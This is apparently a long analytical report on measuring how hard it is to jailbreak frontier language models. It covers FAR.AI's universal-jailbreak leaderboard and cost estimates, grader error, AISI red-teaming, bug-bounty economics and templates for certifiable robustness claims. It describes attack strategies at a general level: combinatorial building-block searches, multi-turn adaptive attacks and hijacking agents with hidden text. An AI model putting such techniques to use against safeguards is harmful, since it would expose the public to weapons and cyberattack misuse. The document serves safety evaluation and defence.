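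FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini, adding the random and expert finds together. Each is a separate combination of building blocks, but two combinations may differ only in a minor addition. By the same standard, the 6.3% success rate implies that Grok has more than six million universal jailbreaks, which is not a plausible count of separate flaws.

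The Good–Turing estimate depends heavily on the choice of unit. If the unit is the combination, the 63 random finds on Grok are almost certainly all different, because they came from 1,000 draws from more than 100 million combinations. The estimated chance that the next find will be new is then 100%. If the unit is the core strategy, there are only 23 kinds, so at most 22 can appear exactly once among 63 finds, and the estimate cannot exceed 22/63, or 35%.

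A practical rule would be to count two jailbreaks as one if a single fix stops both. This is the count that matters to the developer, but nobody can calculate it until the fix exists, and a broad fix may stop dozens of jailbreaks that looked unrelated.

Researchers also disagree about which jailbreaks count as universal. OpenAI's best automated attack on GPT-5.6 succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks before the company strengthened its safeguards, and on none afterwards. OpenAI calls this attack a universal jailbreak, but 10% is far below FAR.AI's threshold of 75%. Davies defines a universal jailbreak more practically, as one that lets users carry out harmful processes that take many exchanges with the model.

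Counts can be much higher when jailbreaks don't have to be universal. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 0DIN, a bug-bounty program for AI models, had 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, which is consistent with these counts. The figure for Fable 5 is a minimum, because 0DIN lost access to the model after trying only jailbreaks it already knew.

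### From finds to dollars

FAR.AI reports that universal jailbreaks cost an average of $58 each to find on Grok and $278 on Gemini. Timm and colleagues calculated these averages by dividing what they spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. At $58 each, the 63 found on Grok would have cost about $3,700 in total.

A real attacker may need only one jailbreak, so an appendix to the study estimates the cost of a first find separately. It imagines an attacker who goes through the candidates in random order and tests each one on 8 requests. If a candidate works on at least half, the attacker extends the test to 103 requests, and stops at the first candidate that works on at least 75% of them. The estimate is a product of four factors:

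cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × redundancy

The price per attempt is the average fee the developer charges for processing the prompt and the answer.

The average number of attempts per candidate is 8 + s × (103 − 8), where s is the average chance of passing the short test. If s is 20%, the average is 27 attempts. The 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation, and gives the attacker an 80% chance of accepting a jailbreak that works 85% of the time but only a 5% chance of accepting one that works 75% of the time.

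The researchers estimate each candidate's chance of passing both tests, then divide the number of candidates by the sum of these chances to get the average number needed per success. If 1,000 candidates have chances that add up to 50, the attacker needs 20 candidates on average. For the longer test, they give less weight to unreliable attacks, treating measured success rates below 50% as 0% and those above 90% as 100%.

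The redundancy factor corrects for near-duplicates. For each pair of candidates, Timm and colleagues divide the number of building blocks the two share by the number that appear in either, leaving out any block common to all candidates. Two attacks with three blocks each, two of them shared, have an overlap of 2/4, or 0.5. If n successful attacks are equally likely to pass and have an average overlap of r, the factor works out as

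1 + (n − 1) × r

For ten attacks, the factor ranges from 1 if they have nothing in common to 10 if they are identical. With an average overlap of 0.2, it is 2.8. At a made-up price of one cent per attempt, the complete estimate for the example is $0.01 × 27 × 20 × 2.8, or about $15.

The real estimates for a first find are higher:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
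| Biological | None found | None found |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $581 |

Readers can easily confuse these figures with the averages. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, Grok's weakest domain was "reachable for $24", which is the average cost per find for cyberattacks. The estimated cost of a first find in that domain is $206, the highest of Grok's four figures. Cyberattacks are therefore Grok's weakest domain by average cost per find but one of its stronger ones by estimated cost of a first find.

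In a purely random search, the average cost per attack found should be about the same as the expected cost of finding the first one. They differ here because the formula assumes a longer final test, marks down unreliable attacks and multiplies by the redundancy factor.

The redundancy factor is the most questionable part. If an attacker tries candidates in random order, the wait for the first success depends on how many candidates work, not on how similar those are to each other. The factor also grows with the number of candidates tested. Suppose the average overlap is 0.2 and 1% of candidates succeed. A test of 1,000 candidates has 10 successes and a factor of 2.8, while a test of 2,000 has 20 successes and a factor of 4.8. The estimated cost rises by about 70%, although the model and the attacker are the same.

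Near-duplicate attacks matter more after testers find the first one, because a developer may be able to stop all of them at once. An assessor would do better to report redundancy as a separate number.

Timm and colleagues checked how much their other assumptions affect the result. When they varied the short test, the typical cost of finding a first attack on Grok ranged from $120 to $925. The order of the models did not change, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts.

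### The bound of $14,200

If a model has no universal jailbreaks, the formula divides by a number close to zero and the cost becomes infinite. Timm and colleagues therefore replace the sum of the candidates' chances with about 3, the figure from the rule of three. They conclude that finding a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost more than $14,200.

The study does not publish the prices and pass rates behind this figure, so outsiders cannot recalculate it. The same $14,200 appears for both models in all five domains, for Grok and Gemini in biology, and for an attacker who skips the short test and makes 103 attempts with every candidate. Costs with such different inputs should not be equal, so the figure looks like a common ceiling rather than a separate estimate for each case.

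Timm and colleagues describe the bound as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least that much. This is too strong, because the rule of three limits the average cost, and any one attacker may succeed for less. If the average were exactly $14,200, someone who spent a tenth of that would have about a 10% chance of success.

The price also depends on FAR.AI's tools. It covers usage fees but not the labour of collecting 67 building blocks and writing software to combine them, so the search would cost a beginner more. A skilled attacker with better tools might pay much less.

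Most importantly, the study leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these can be especially effective against the best-defended models, but running them on every request would have cost too much. One method they excluded is Boundary Point Jailbreaking. AISI, which announced it in February 2026, says that it generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, is open about the omission and says the test is deliberately not the hardest possible, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

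Leaving out adaptive attacks can change the ranking of models as well as the cost. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes how the network company Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker responds to refusals. Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate rose from about 18% on single prompts to 73% in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high failure rate on single prompts but the lowest of all in conversations, about 8%. Claude models had the best results on single prompts but failed 11% to 16% of the time in conversations. Cisco did not test for universal jailbreaks, but its results are a good reason not to assume that FAR.AI's ranking would hold under a different kind of attack.

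The grader is another weakness. FAR.AI staff labelled 600 answers by hand and rechecked every case where the grader disagreed. The grader had wrongly counted only 2.3% of the harmless answers as jailbreaks, but it had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues note that they may have undercounted jailbreaks but say this does not affect comparisons between models.

The grader's misses matter more for a claim that no universal jailbreak exists. If they are spread evenly, an attack that works on every request scores about 76%, just above the 75% threshold, and would fail the final stage about a third of the time. An attack that works on 90% of requests scores about 69% and would usually fail. In biology, where the grader missed a third of the real jailbreaks, even an attack that works on every request would average 67%.

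The grader's misses can't be spread quite so evenly. If they were, the expert could hardly have found 385 universal jailbreaks on Grok, and ten attacks did pass in biology on Grok 4.3. But FAR.AI has no direct evidence of how often the grader misses a jailbreak on a Claude or GPT model, because the 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in its hand-labelled sample contained no real jailbreaks. All 246 in the sample came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3.

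### GPT-5.6 Sol under expert attack

AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch. According to OpenAI's system card of 9 July 2026, some of these jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks in which the model found software flaws and wrote programs to exploit them, and they did not appear to make the model less capable. OpenAI does not name the version that AISI attacked, but says that where the card names no model, its description of the safeguards applies to the whole GPT-5.6 family, including Sol.

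FAR.AI tested Sol in the week of 13 July and found nothing. Several differences from AISI's testing could explain this. OpenAI had worked to fix the jailbreaks that AISI reported, so FAR.AI attacked a better-protected system. AISI's testers could adapt their attacks, and they had privileged information about the safeguards. They also tried long tasks in which the model acts on its own, whereas FAR.AI sent single requests, sometimes with scripted follow-ups.

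The fixes probably don't account for all of it. OpenAI reports that AISI expects further testing to reveal similar jailbreaks, and OpenAI itself thinks some universal jailbreaks likely exist for any model. An assessor should therefore assume that Sol probably still had a universal jailbreak in the week when FAR.AI searched and found none.

The effort needed to find it is harder to estimate. OpenAI gives neither the number of rounds nor the hours AISI spent on each. AISI's list of red-team posts, which runs to 23 November 2026, includes none about GPT-5.6's safeguards.

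There is a firmer number for the older GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on it, but AISI had developed one for cyberattacks in six hours, as The Decoder reported. If three experts had worked for all six hours at $150 an hour, their labour would have cost $2,700, less than a fifth of $14,200. OpenAI updated the safeguards after AISI's test, and criminals might need longer than AISI did. Even so, an assessor should treat the $14,200 as the price of one kind of search and as weak evidence of what an expert would have to spend.

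## How pay and rules shape the effort testers make

Whether anyone carries out a search like FAR.AI's depends on what they expect to get for it. Bounties and contests pay mostly for success. To understand why nobody reported a jailbreak, an assessor therefore has to look at how large the reward was, who could claim it and who judged the claims.

### When a search is worth a tester's time

Suppose a tester has a chance p of finding a qualifying jailbreak in the next hour, the reward is R, and the tester could earn w an hour doing something else. A tester who cares only about money keeps searching while

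p × R > w

A tester who finds a jailbreak worth V elsewhere, for instance to a criminal or in a later contest, will report it only if the reward R is greater than V. A higher V gives the tester more reason to search but less reason to tell the developer, so when the reward is low, a skilled search may find jailbreaks and still produce no reports.

If entrants value their time at $100 an hour, a single $25,000 prize pays for 250 hours of work across all of them. Ten people could spend 25 hours each, or 250 people could spend one, but if the total exceeds 250 hours, they would earn less than $100 an hour on average. The 250 hours is a maximum, because it assumes that someone is certain to win. If the entrants think there is a one-in-five chance that anyone will succeed, the prize is worth $5,000 to them as a group and pays for 50 hours. The same prize therefore pays for less effort on systems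 that look harder to break.

Whether a prize pays enough for a tester's time depends heavily on skill. In Anthropic's 2025 demo, contestants found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At $100 an hour, that time would be worth $370,000, so a $25,000 prize is far too little for the average contestant. But the people who later broke a similar design reported needing 27 hours on average, so the same prize would pay them more than $900 an hour.

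### Effort that the money does not explain

Participants in Anthropic's first bounty worked an estimated 3,000 hours or more. The top reward was $15,000 for each universal jailbreak, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Nobody found one, so the $95,000 Anthropic paid must have gone to partial successes. That is at most $32 an hour, and at $100 an hour the same money would have paid for only 950 hours.

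Some participants probably valued their time at less than $100 an hour, and others may have overrated their chances. But people also attack AI systems for reasons other than money. Contestants in the 2025 demo had worked for two days before Anthropic announced cash prizes.

In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) surveyed 159 people who hunt for software flaws. The hunters rated money and the chance to learn as the most important benefits, and reputation as among the least important. This was surprising because earlier work, such as *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), had treated reputation as an important motive. People may not like to admit that they want to be admired, so the survey probably doesn't settle how much reputation matters.

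Unpaid effort is useful, but an assessor can't count on getting it again. Testers who enjoy attacking a famous company's new safeguard may lose interest by its fifth revision. The 2016 paper cites evidence that many organisations received fewer reports as their bounty programs went on, even though higher pay was associated with more reports.

### What Google got for higher rewards

The best evidence on whether pay changes how testers search comes from Google. In July 2024 the company raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems, which it calls Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the 18 months before the change with the six months after.

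Reports of genuine flaws rose by about 37% overall, but the increase was very uneven.

| Type of flaw | Average reward before and after | Flaws per month before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High or critical severity | $2,292 and $7,558 | 9.9 and 15.3 |
| Exceptionally good report | $5,064 and $13,017 | 1.5 and 4.7 |

Economists measure how finds respond to pay as an elasticity, the percentage change in finds divided by the percentage change in pay. This elasticity was 0.24 for severe flaws but 1.34 for exceptionally good reports. Wang and colleagues estimate 7.24 for Tier 0 flaws, though the 95% interval runs from 2.2 to 32 because finds rose by only three a month.

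A small group of very productive researchers joined, and people already in the program found more of the valuable flaws, but the number of newcomers barely changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants come across flaws incidentally and hardly respond to pay, while a minority of professionals go where pay is higher. They can't rule out other causes, but there was no significant change over the same period in two Google programs that kept their old rewards.

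If jailbreak hunters behave similarly, the number of people who sign up for a bounty is weak evidence of how well it detects flaws. In 2023 more than 4,500 people had registered for OpenAI's security bounty, according to The Record's *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*, but by mid-June the company had accepted only 50 flaws. An assessor would learn more from how many proven experts took part and what the reward was at the time.

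### A tenfold raise after half a day

Organisers can easily misjudge how much to pay testers. In Generative Red Team 2, a 2024 DEF CON challenge, entrants attacked the claims in a model card. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that the organisers told a packed session that the hackers would fail to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model, and deliberately gave them little direction.

GRT2's organizers raised the main bounty from $50 to $500 after half a day of judging. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains that many entrants had submitted single prompts that produced a bad answer. Such prompts are easy to find, while evidence that the model card needs changing takes far more work. At $100 an hour, the original bounty paid for half an hour of that work, and the new one paid for five hours.

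The organisers also created a $50 tier for single prompts and judged all the earlier reports again. They paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks, and then excluded jailbreaks from the lower tier. These changes were sensible for a contest meant partly to teach people. In certification, they would split the testing into two campaigns with different pay and rules, and the assessor would have to report the hours and results for each. The assessor could still learn from the raise, because a sharp increase in valid reports afterwards would show that a null result at the old rate would have been weak evidence.

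### What AI developers pay for

OpenAI has run bounties for biological jailbreaks since July 2025, when it offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to ten questions with a single prompt (OpenAI, 2025). A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same prizes that September. In April 2026, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* kept the $25,000 prize but cut the number of questions to five and covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, a version of the company's coding tool. A null result there would have been weak evidence about the same model in ChatGPT, where the safeguards might differ.

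In July 2026, OpenAI made the biology bounty an ongoing program and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). All of these programs required applicants to pass vetting and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is reasonable when the subject is biological weapons, but testers lose much of the publicity they could gain, so the cash has to make up for that loss.

Anthropic's top reward was $15,000 in 2024, then $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of unreleased classifiers (Anthropic, 2025), and has since risen to $35,000. Anthropic limited the $25,000 program to invited testers so that it could respond quickly. Slow responses were among the biggest complaints in Akgul and colleagues' survey, so a smaller program may get more work out of each participant. In July 2026, Anthropic opened a bounty for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities, with its own severity scale (El lado del mal, *Anthropic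 Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")*, 2026).

OpenAI's public safety bounty, launched in March, excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). It pays for problems such as hidden text that hijacks an AI agent, a system that acts on a user's behalf. The maximum reward is $7,500, according to Quinn, a reporter for the technology site DIGIT.

OpenAI's large reward increases of November 2026 apply to a separate bounty for ordinary security flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. The highest base reward stayed at $100,000.

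Public contests instead pay testers from a prize pool. Gray Swan's October 2026 contest offered $300,000 in prizes for hijacking AI agents, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes. At $100 an hour, the prize money would pay for 3,000 hours of testing.

| Program | What it pays for | Most it pays | Who can enter |
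| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Vetted applicants |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biology | $35,000 each | Vetted applicants |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked agents and similar flaws, but not jailbreaks | $7,500 | The public |
| OpenAI security bounty | Ordinary security flaws | $172,000 with bonuses | Outside researchers |
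| Gray Swan contest | Hijacked agents | $300,000 in total | The public |

A professional who could do any of this work has a clear financial reason to look for ordinary security flaws. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, also told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. The company therefore offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and invites its best contestants to work on real testing projects. Some entrants may care more about the prospect of that work than about the prize.

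### Checking a complaint about low pay

The June 2026 forum post criticizes the developers' programs as too narrow and raises the possibility that OpenAI defines valid reports strictly to save money. According to the post, OpenAI had rewarded only six reports under its safety bounty since July 2025, and the average payout over the latest three months was $250.

The post gives the wrong start date. OpenAI announced the program on 25 March 2026, so the six rewards came from about three months of operation rather than a year. The post also objects to a rule that testers must be able to reproduce a flaw at least 50% of the time. It treats the rule as applying to every report, but in OpenAI's announcement it applies only to hijacked agents. The post correctly described the biology bounty as a three-month program with a $25,000 reward, but that description went out of date in July.

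The complaint about amounts is better supported. According to the post, the program's minimum reward was $250, so if the average was also $250, every reward in those three months was the minimum. Six such rewards would total $1,500, or 15 hours of work at $100 an hour. But average rewards can be low for security flaws too. OpenAI paid an average of about $786 for each of the 50 flaws it accepted in its security bounty in 2023, when the maximum was $20,000.

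None of this shows that OpenAI judged reports unfairly. The post's most likely explanation is that the systems were already fairly robust, but a shortage of interested testers would produce the same numbers. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish the reports it rejects or its reasons for rejecting them.

### Reading security from a price

If pay determines how hard people search, an unclaimed reward might measure security. Schechter (2002) proposed this for ordinary software in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*. He defined a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it.

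A developer can put a lower limit on that cost by offering a fixed reward for every new flaw and repairing each one until the reports stop. If nobody claims a standing offer of $50,000, the developer can argue that finding a flaw costs more than that. An upper limit is simpler to set. If someone sells a working jailbreak of a rival's model for $10,000, breaking that model costs at most that much. A trusted third party would confirm the sale without revealing the flaw. Schechter also suggested starting with a low reward and raising it until someone sells, so that the developer doesn't overpay.

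The market price of a jailbreak is attractive as evidence for certification because it rests on offers that people have actually accepted or refused, rather than on an argument about expert hours. An assessor can verify a sale, whereas FAR.AI's dollar figures are calculations. A sale proves that someone was willing to supply a jailbreak at that price. An unclaimed offer is weaker evidence that a jailbreak would cost more, because the right people may not have been looking.

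An unclaimed bounty is especially likely to overstate the cost of breaking a model when few capable testers take part. Suppose five people in the world could break a model in 100 hours, at a cost of $10,000 each, and none of them has applied to the bounty. A $50,000 offer will go unclaimed even though the true cost to break the model is $10,000. If the reward rises over time, a tester who is confident that nobody else will find the same flaw can also wait for a higher price. Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, treats Schechter's scheme as an auction in which testers compete to sell, and points out that this competition makes them sell early.

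Other buyers also make it harder to set the price. Governments sometimes acquire serious software flaws, and *Navigating vulnerability markets and bug bounty programs* weighs this as a public policy option. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which describes a study with researchers from MIT and Harvard, reports that price alone does not control the market for undisclosed flaws. A tester can also sell the same flaw both to the developer and to criminals who want to use it before it is fixed. Ozment proposes withholding part of the reward if attacks appear before the developer has fixed the flaw, but admits that this works only if the amount withheld exceeds what criminals would pay.

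For severe misuse, the most serious problem is probably the gap between the reward and the flaw's value to an attacker. Schechter's reasoning applies to thieves, who won't spend $1,000 to steal $100. But a group that wants to build a biological weapon isn't seeking profit and might spend ten times the $50,000 that OpenAI offers. An unclaimed $50,000 reward could therefore be good evidence that a jailbreak costs more than $50,000, yet give little reassurance about such a group.

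Raising the reward to match would be expensive, since the scheme requires the developer to buy every new flaw. At Anthropic's maximum of $35,000 each, the 448 universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI counted on Grok 4.5 would cost about $15.7 million. Jailbreaks are also harder to repair than most software flaws. The Record quotes OpenAI as saying that it excluded model problems from its 2023 bounty because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". If each repair leaves close variants that still work, the reports may never stop, in which case the developer would never get its lower limit.

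Price therefore works better for comparing systems than as an absolute measure. If two developers offer the same testers the same reward on the same terms, and the testers claim one developer's reward every week but never claim the other's, the difference is meaningful.

### Developers who judge attacks on their own systems

In most of these programs the developer chooses the target, writes the rules and decides who has won. Anthropic, for example, pays according to its own internal grading rubric. When the result will support a certificate, a developer that rejects a borderline report saves the reward and can still claim that no one succeeded, which is likely to be worth far more than $35,000.

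This can matter even when the judge is honest. In its first bounty, Anthropic had a defensible reason not to count the report that relied on a software error, but another judge could reasonably have counted it.

As a remedy, Ozment proposes that a trusted third party verify each report, rank its severity and pay the reward from money the developer has placed in escrow. He notes that an outsider will know the product less well, which makes checking harder. Schechter's design deals with this by requiring a working demonstration with every report. For jailbreaks, the equivalent would be a set of questions and a pass mark that the developer gives the judge before testing starts and can't change afterwards.

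Gray Swan is already something like a third party, but developers pay for its prizes and hire it to test their models. An assessor who relied on such a company would want the company's fee not to depend on whether contestants succeeded.

The forum post recommends that developers publish real examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. This would help testers decide whether a program is worth their time and discourage unfair rejections. For the most dangerous subjects, where even a summary might help an attacker, the developer could publish only the number of rejections under each rule and let the assessor read the full reports. The non-disclosure agreements would need an exception that lets testers take disputed decisions to the assessor.

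### Reasons to keep a jailbreak quiet

A serious find shortly before a launch can cause weeks of delay, and an internal red-teamer's manager may be responsible for the launch date. The tester then has a personal reason to call the flaw minor or to stop looking, even though the payoff model suggests that testers who are paid whether or not they find anything should be willing to report every flaw. Planting flaws and reading the red team's logs directly would help an assessor notice if testers are holding back. If the logs show that employees found a planted flaw but the assessor never received their report, the problem is in the reporting rather than the search.

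Ozment worries that engineers could also distort results by creating a flaw, telling an outside tester about it and sharing the reward. He suggests contractual penalties and sting operations, though he doubts that a company can eliminate the risk. An AI developer faces a similar risk from employees who know where its filters are weak.

Contestants have a different reason to hold back techniques. The developer will try to block any they report, so they may be unable to use them in later contests. Suppose a tester could have claimed OpenAI's $25,000 biology reward but knew it was about to double to $50,000. Waiting would have paid more on average if the jailbreak had more than a 50% chance of still working and still being new.

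When OpenAI changed its security bounty in November, it applied the new reward ranges to reports still awaiting a reward and paid the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days. Testers who expect such treatment have less to lose by reporting early.

Waiting to report a technique also becomes riskier as more people and models search for the same one. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic cut the time before it publishes serious software flaws from 90 days to 30, partly because different finders increasingly discover the same flaw. If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, a withheld technique will lose its value faster.

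Ozment would keep the number of testers secret so that no tester can be sure of having no competition and groups find it harder to agree to wait for a higher price. An assessor needs that number to judge a campaign that finds nothing, but the organisers can reveal it after the campaign ends.

### Paying for hours as well as finds

Many of these problems come from paying only for success. An assessor could instead pay testers for documented hours of attack, with a bonus for each valid find. Testers would have less to lose by logging their failures, and they would have a reason to work on systems they don't expect to break.

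Suppose the assessor pays $80 an hour and adds a $25,000 prize. Testers who want $100 an hour need the prize to cover the other $20. If they think there is a one-in-five chance that anyone will win, the prize is worth $5,000 to them, which covers the $20 for 250 hours. If the prize were their only pay, it would cover 50 hours. Adding the hourly pay raises the assessor's expected bill from $5,000 to $25,000, so each hour still costs $100, but the assessor gets five times as many hours.

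Testers paid by the hour can work slowly, exaggerate their hours or run a script while they do something else. The assessor could catch the crudest cheating from query logs, and the prize gives testers some reason to use the time well. The assessor would still have to choose testers carefully, because an hour of a beginner's work is worth much less than an hour of an expert's.

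## Turning test results into claims that can be certified

Suppose an assessor has paid 30 testers to attack a chatbot for a month and nobody has found a universal jailbreak. The assessor still has to decide what to certify. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), a project on evaluating what AI can do in biology, separates what an evaluation examines from what its findings can establish. The month of attacks could support a modest claim that the testing took place. It could also support part of an ambitious claim that the chatbot adds little risk to the world, but that claim also depends on facts about criminals that no red team can measure.

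### Four claims of rising strength

| Claim | What would be enough evidence | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testers carried out testing of a stated kind | Complete logs and a report that outsiders can check | Records that contradict the description |
| The system resists a list of known attacks | Results for every listed attack, or a random sample, on the certified version | One listed attack that meets the success criterion |
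| Attackers of a stated kind need at least a stated effort | Enough attack time from testers at least as capable as those attackers | Attackers of that kind who succeed sooner or more often than the claim allows |
| Expected harm is below a threshold | An effort estimate, plus sound estimates of how many people would attempt misuse, how long they would persist and how much damage they would do | An error in the inputs large enough to push the estimate over the threshold, or harm at a clearly higher rate |

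The first claim could be true even of a system that failed against every attack, but it is still worth having because nobody can judge a stronger claim without a proper description of the tests. In *STREAM*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting evaluations after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society. It starts with chemical and biological benchmarks, which measure what a model can do. A version for red-teaming would also have to cover testers' hours, pay and failed attempts.

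The claim about effort largely includes the one about known attacks. If a skilled attacker needs at least 40 hours to break the system, the published attacks presumably don't work, since the attacker would have tried them on the first day.

Expected harm also depends on the model's capabilities and on how many people are willing to attack it. A model with no useful knowledge of weapons adds little risk even without safeguards. Shah and colleagues call the argument for such a model an "inability" safety case, and the argument for a dangerous model with tested safeguards a "red teamed" one. A developer with a weak model could therefore support the harm claim without commissioning any attacks. Good safeguards could support a strong effort claim, but the model could still exceed the harm threshold if enough people were willing to put in the effort.

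### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard as a pass mark

The clearest example of a claim about known attacks is the FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which Timm and colleagues published with their leaderboard in July 2026. To meet Version 1.0, a developer must deploy safeguards that stop every known or easily found version of the listed attacks from reliably producing usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The listed attacks are the 67 building blocks and their combinations. In their tests, the researchers used their 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

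Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed those tests, and Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed. A failure is conclusive because one working attack disproves the claim. Timm and colleagues also regard a failure as proof that a model's safeguards are behind the state of the art, since other developers already use publicly described defences that would have helped. They say a pass does not guarantee that a model is secure, because the standard leaves out adaptive attacks and covers only five domains.

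A system can also pass by luck. If one in every 1,000 combinations worked against it, a random draw of 1,000 would miss all of them about 37% of the time. Three separate draws would all miss them only about 5% of the time, so an assessor should draw new combinations at every retest. New draws would also catch a developer who had blocked only the combinations from the previous round. But they wouldn't reveal whether the developer had tuned its safeguards to the 67 building blocks and neglected everything else.

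Test results also depend on the model's settings. Timm and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 at its second-highest level of reasoning, and note that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer. A certificate based on that test should not cover customers who choose a lower setting. For Fable 5 and Sol, the researchers ran the first round of screening at a medium level, which makes those passes a little more convincing.

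### A model effort claim

Developers have made commitments that resemble effort claims but don't specify how much effort. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one from Anthropic, which promised red-teaming to show that "threat actors with realistic access levels and resources" were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. An assessor could not check this without knowing who the actors are and how long they try. The reviewers gave Anthropic's framework 10% for numerical safeguard thresholds because they found none.

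AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, recommends that developers begin by stating what their safeguards must prevent, and adds that the statement should ideally name the threat actors and any assumptions. An effort claim needs several more details. Here is an invented one for the 30 testers:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| System version | Chatbot 4.1, with the filters and settings listed in an annex |
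| Access route | A paid individual account on the company's website, text only |
| Request set | 50 requests about biological weapons, written by outside experts and hidden from the developer's safeguards team |
| Success criterion | One method that gets answers to at least 40 of the requests, each with at least half the useful detail of an unprotected model's answer, according to two independent graders |
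| Attacker class | One person with at least a year's professional experience of attacking language models, public information about the safeguards, the attack software listed in the annex and $5,000 for computing |
| Hours | 40 logged hours per tester, with account bans switched off |
| Rewards | $100 an hour, plus $25,000 for each tester who succeeds |
| Date | Tests from 2 to 27 November 2026, with attack tools available on 2 November |
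| Confidence | 95% |

The certified claim would be that fewer than one in ten attackers of this class would find a universal jailbreak within 40 hours. With no successes among 30 testers, the 95% upper bound on the share who would succeed is 9.5%, using the exact calculation that the rule of three approximates.

Applying the rule of three to the testers' combined 1,200 hours supports a stronger claim, that attackers need at least 400 hours on average, only if every hour is equally productive, and no tester worked past the 40th hour. The claim about 40 hours avoids that assumption but still requires the testers to work separately and to be typical of the attacker class or better.

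One person finding a jailbreak in ten hours would not refute the claim, which allows for a few successes. If the assessor hired 30 new testers and seven succeeded, that would be strong evidence against the claim, because a true rate of 10% would produce seven or more successes less than 3% of the time. If someone published a jailbreak, anyone in the class could succeed within minutes, and the claim would become false that day even though the test had been sound.

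The claim also doesn't cover teams of attackers, employees with inside knowledge, or an attacker who needs a good answer to only one of the 50 questions. For that last attacker, the assessor would need a second claim with a different success criterion and probably a much smaller number of hours.

### From testers' hours to expected harm

To estimate harm from the effort needed to get past safeguards, an assessor needs to know whether 40 hours, or 400, would deter people. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a complete argument from effort to harm for a hypothetical developer. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes this argument as one of several possible paths. The argument concerns novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it counts a "misuse attempt" only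 if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

The developer first has experts on the threat write a set of requests covering each stage of the route to harm, in the proportions that a malicious user would need. The people who build the safeguards don't see these requests. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can substitute safer ones, but has to show that the safeguards block both equally strictly.

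Each tester then tries to get the requests answered, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Testers see their scores and can submit again. Each tester's results are plotted as a curve showing the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent getting past safeguards.

If a tester finds a universal jailbreak after 30 hours, the curve stays near zero for 30 hours and then rises steeply, because the tester could then get through the whole set of requests in an afternoon. In real use the curve might rise more slowly, because the developer in the example updates its safeguards every day and a novice can use only about three answers a day. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer update the safeguards during the test after every three fulfilled requests, or every 24 hours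 if that comes sooner.

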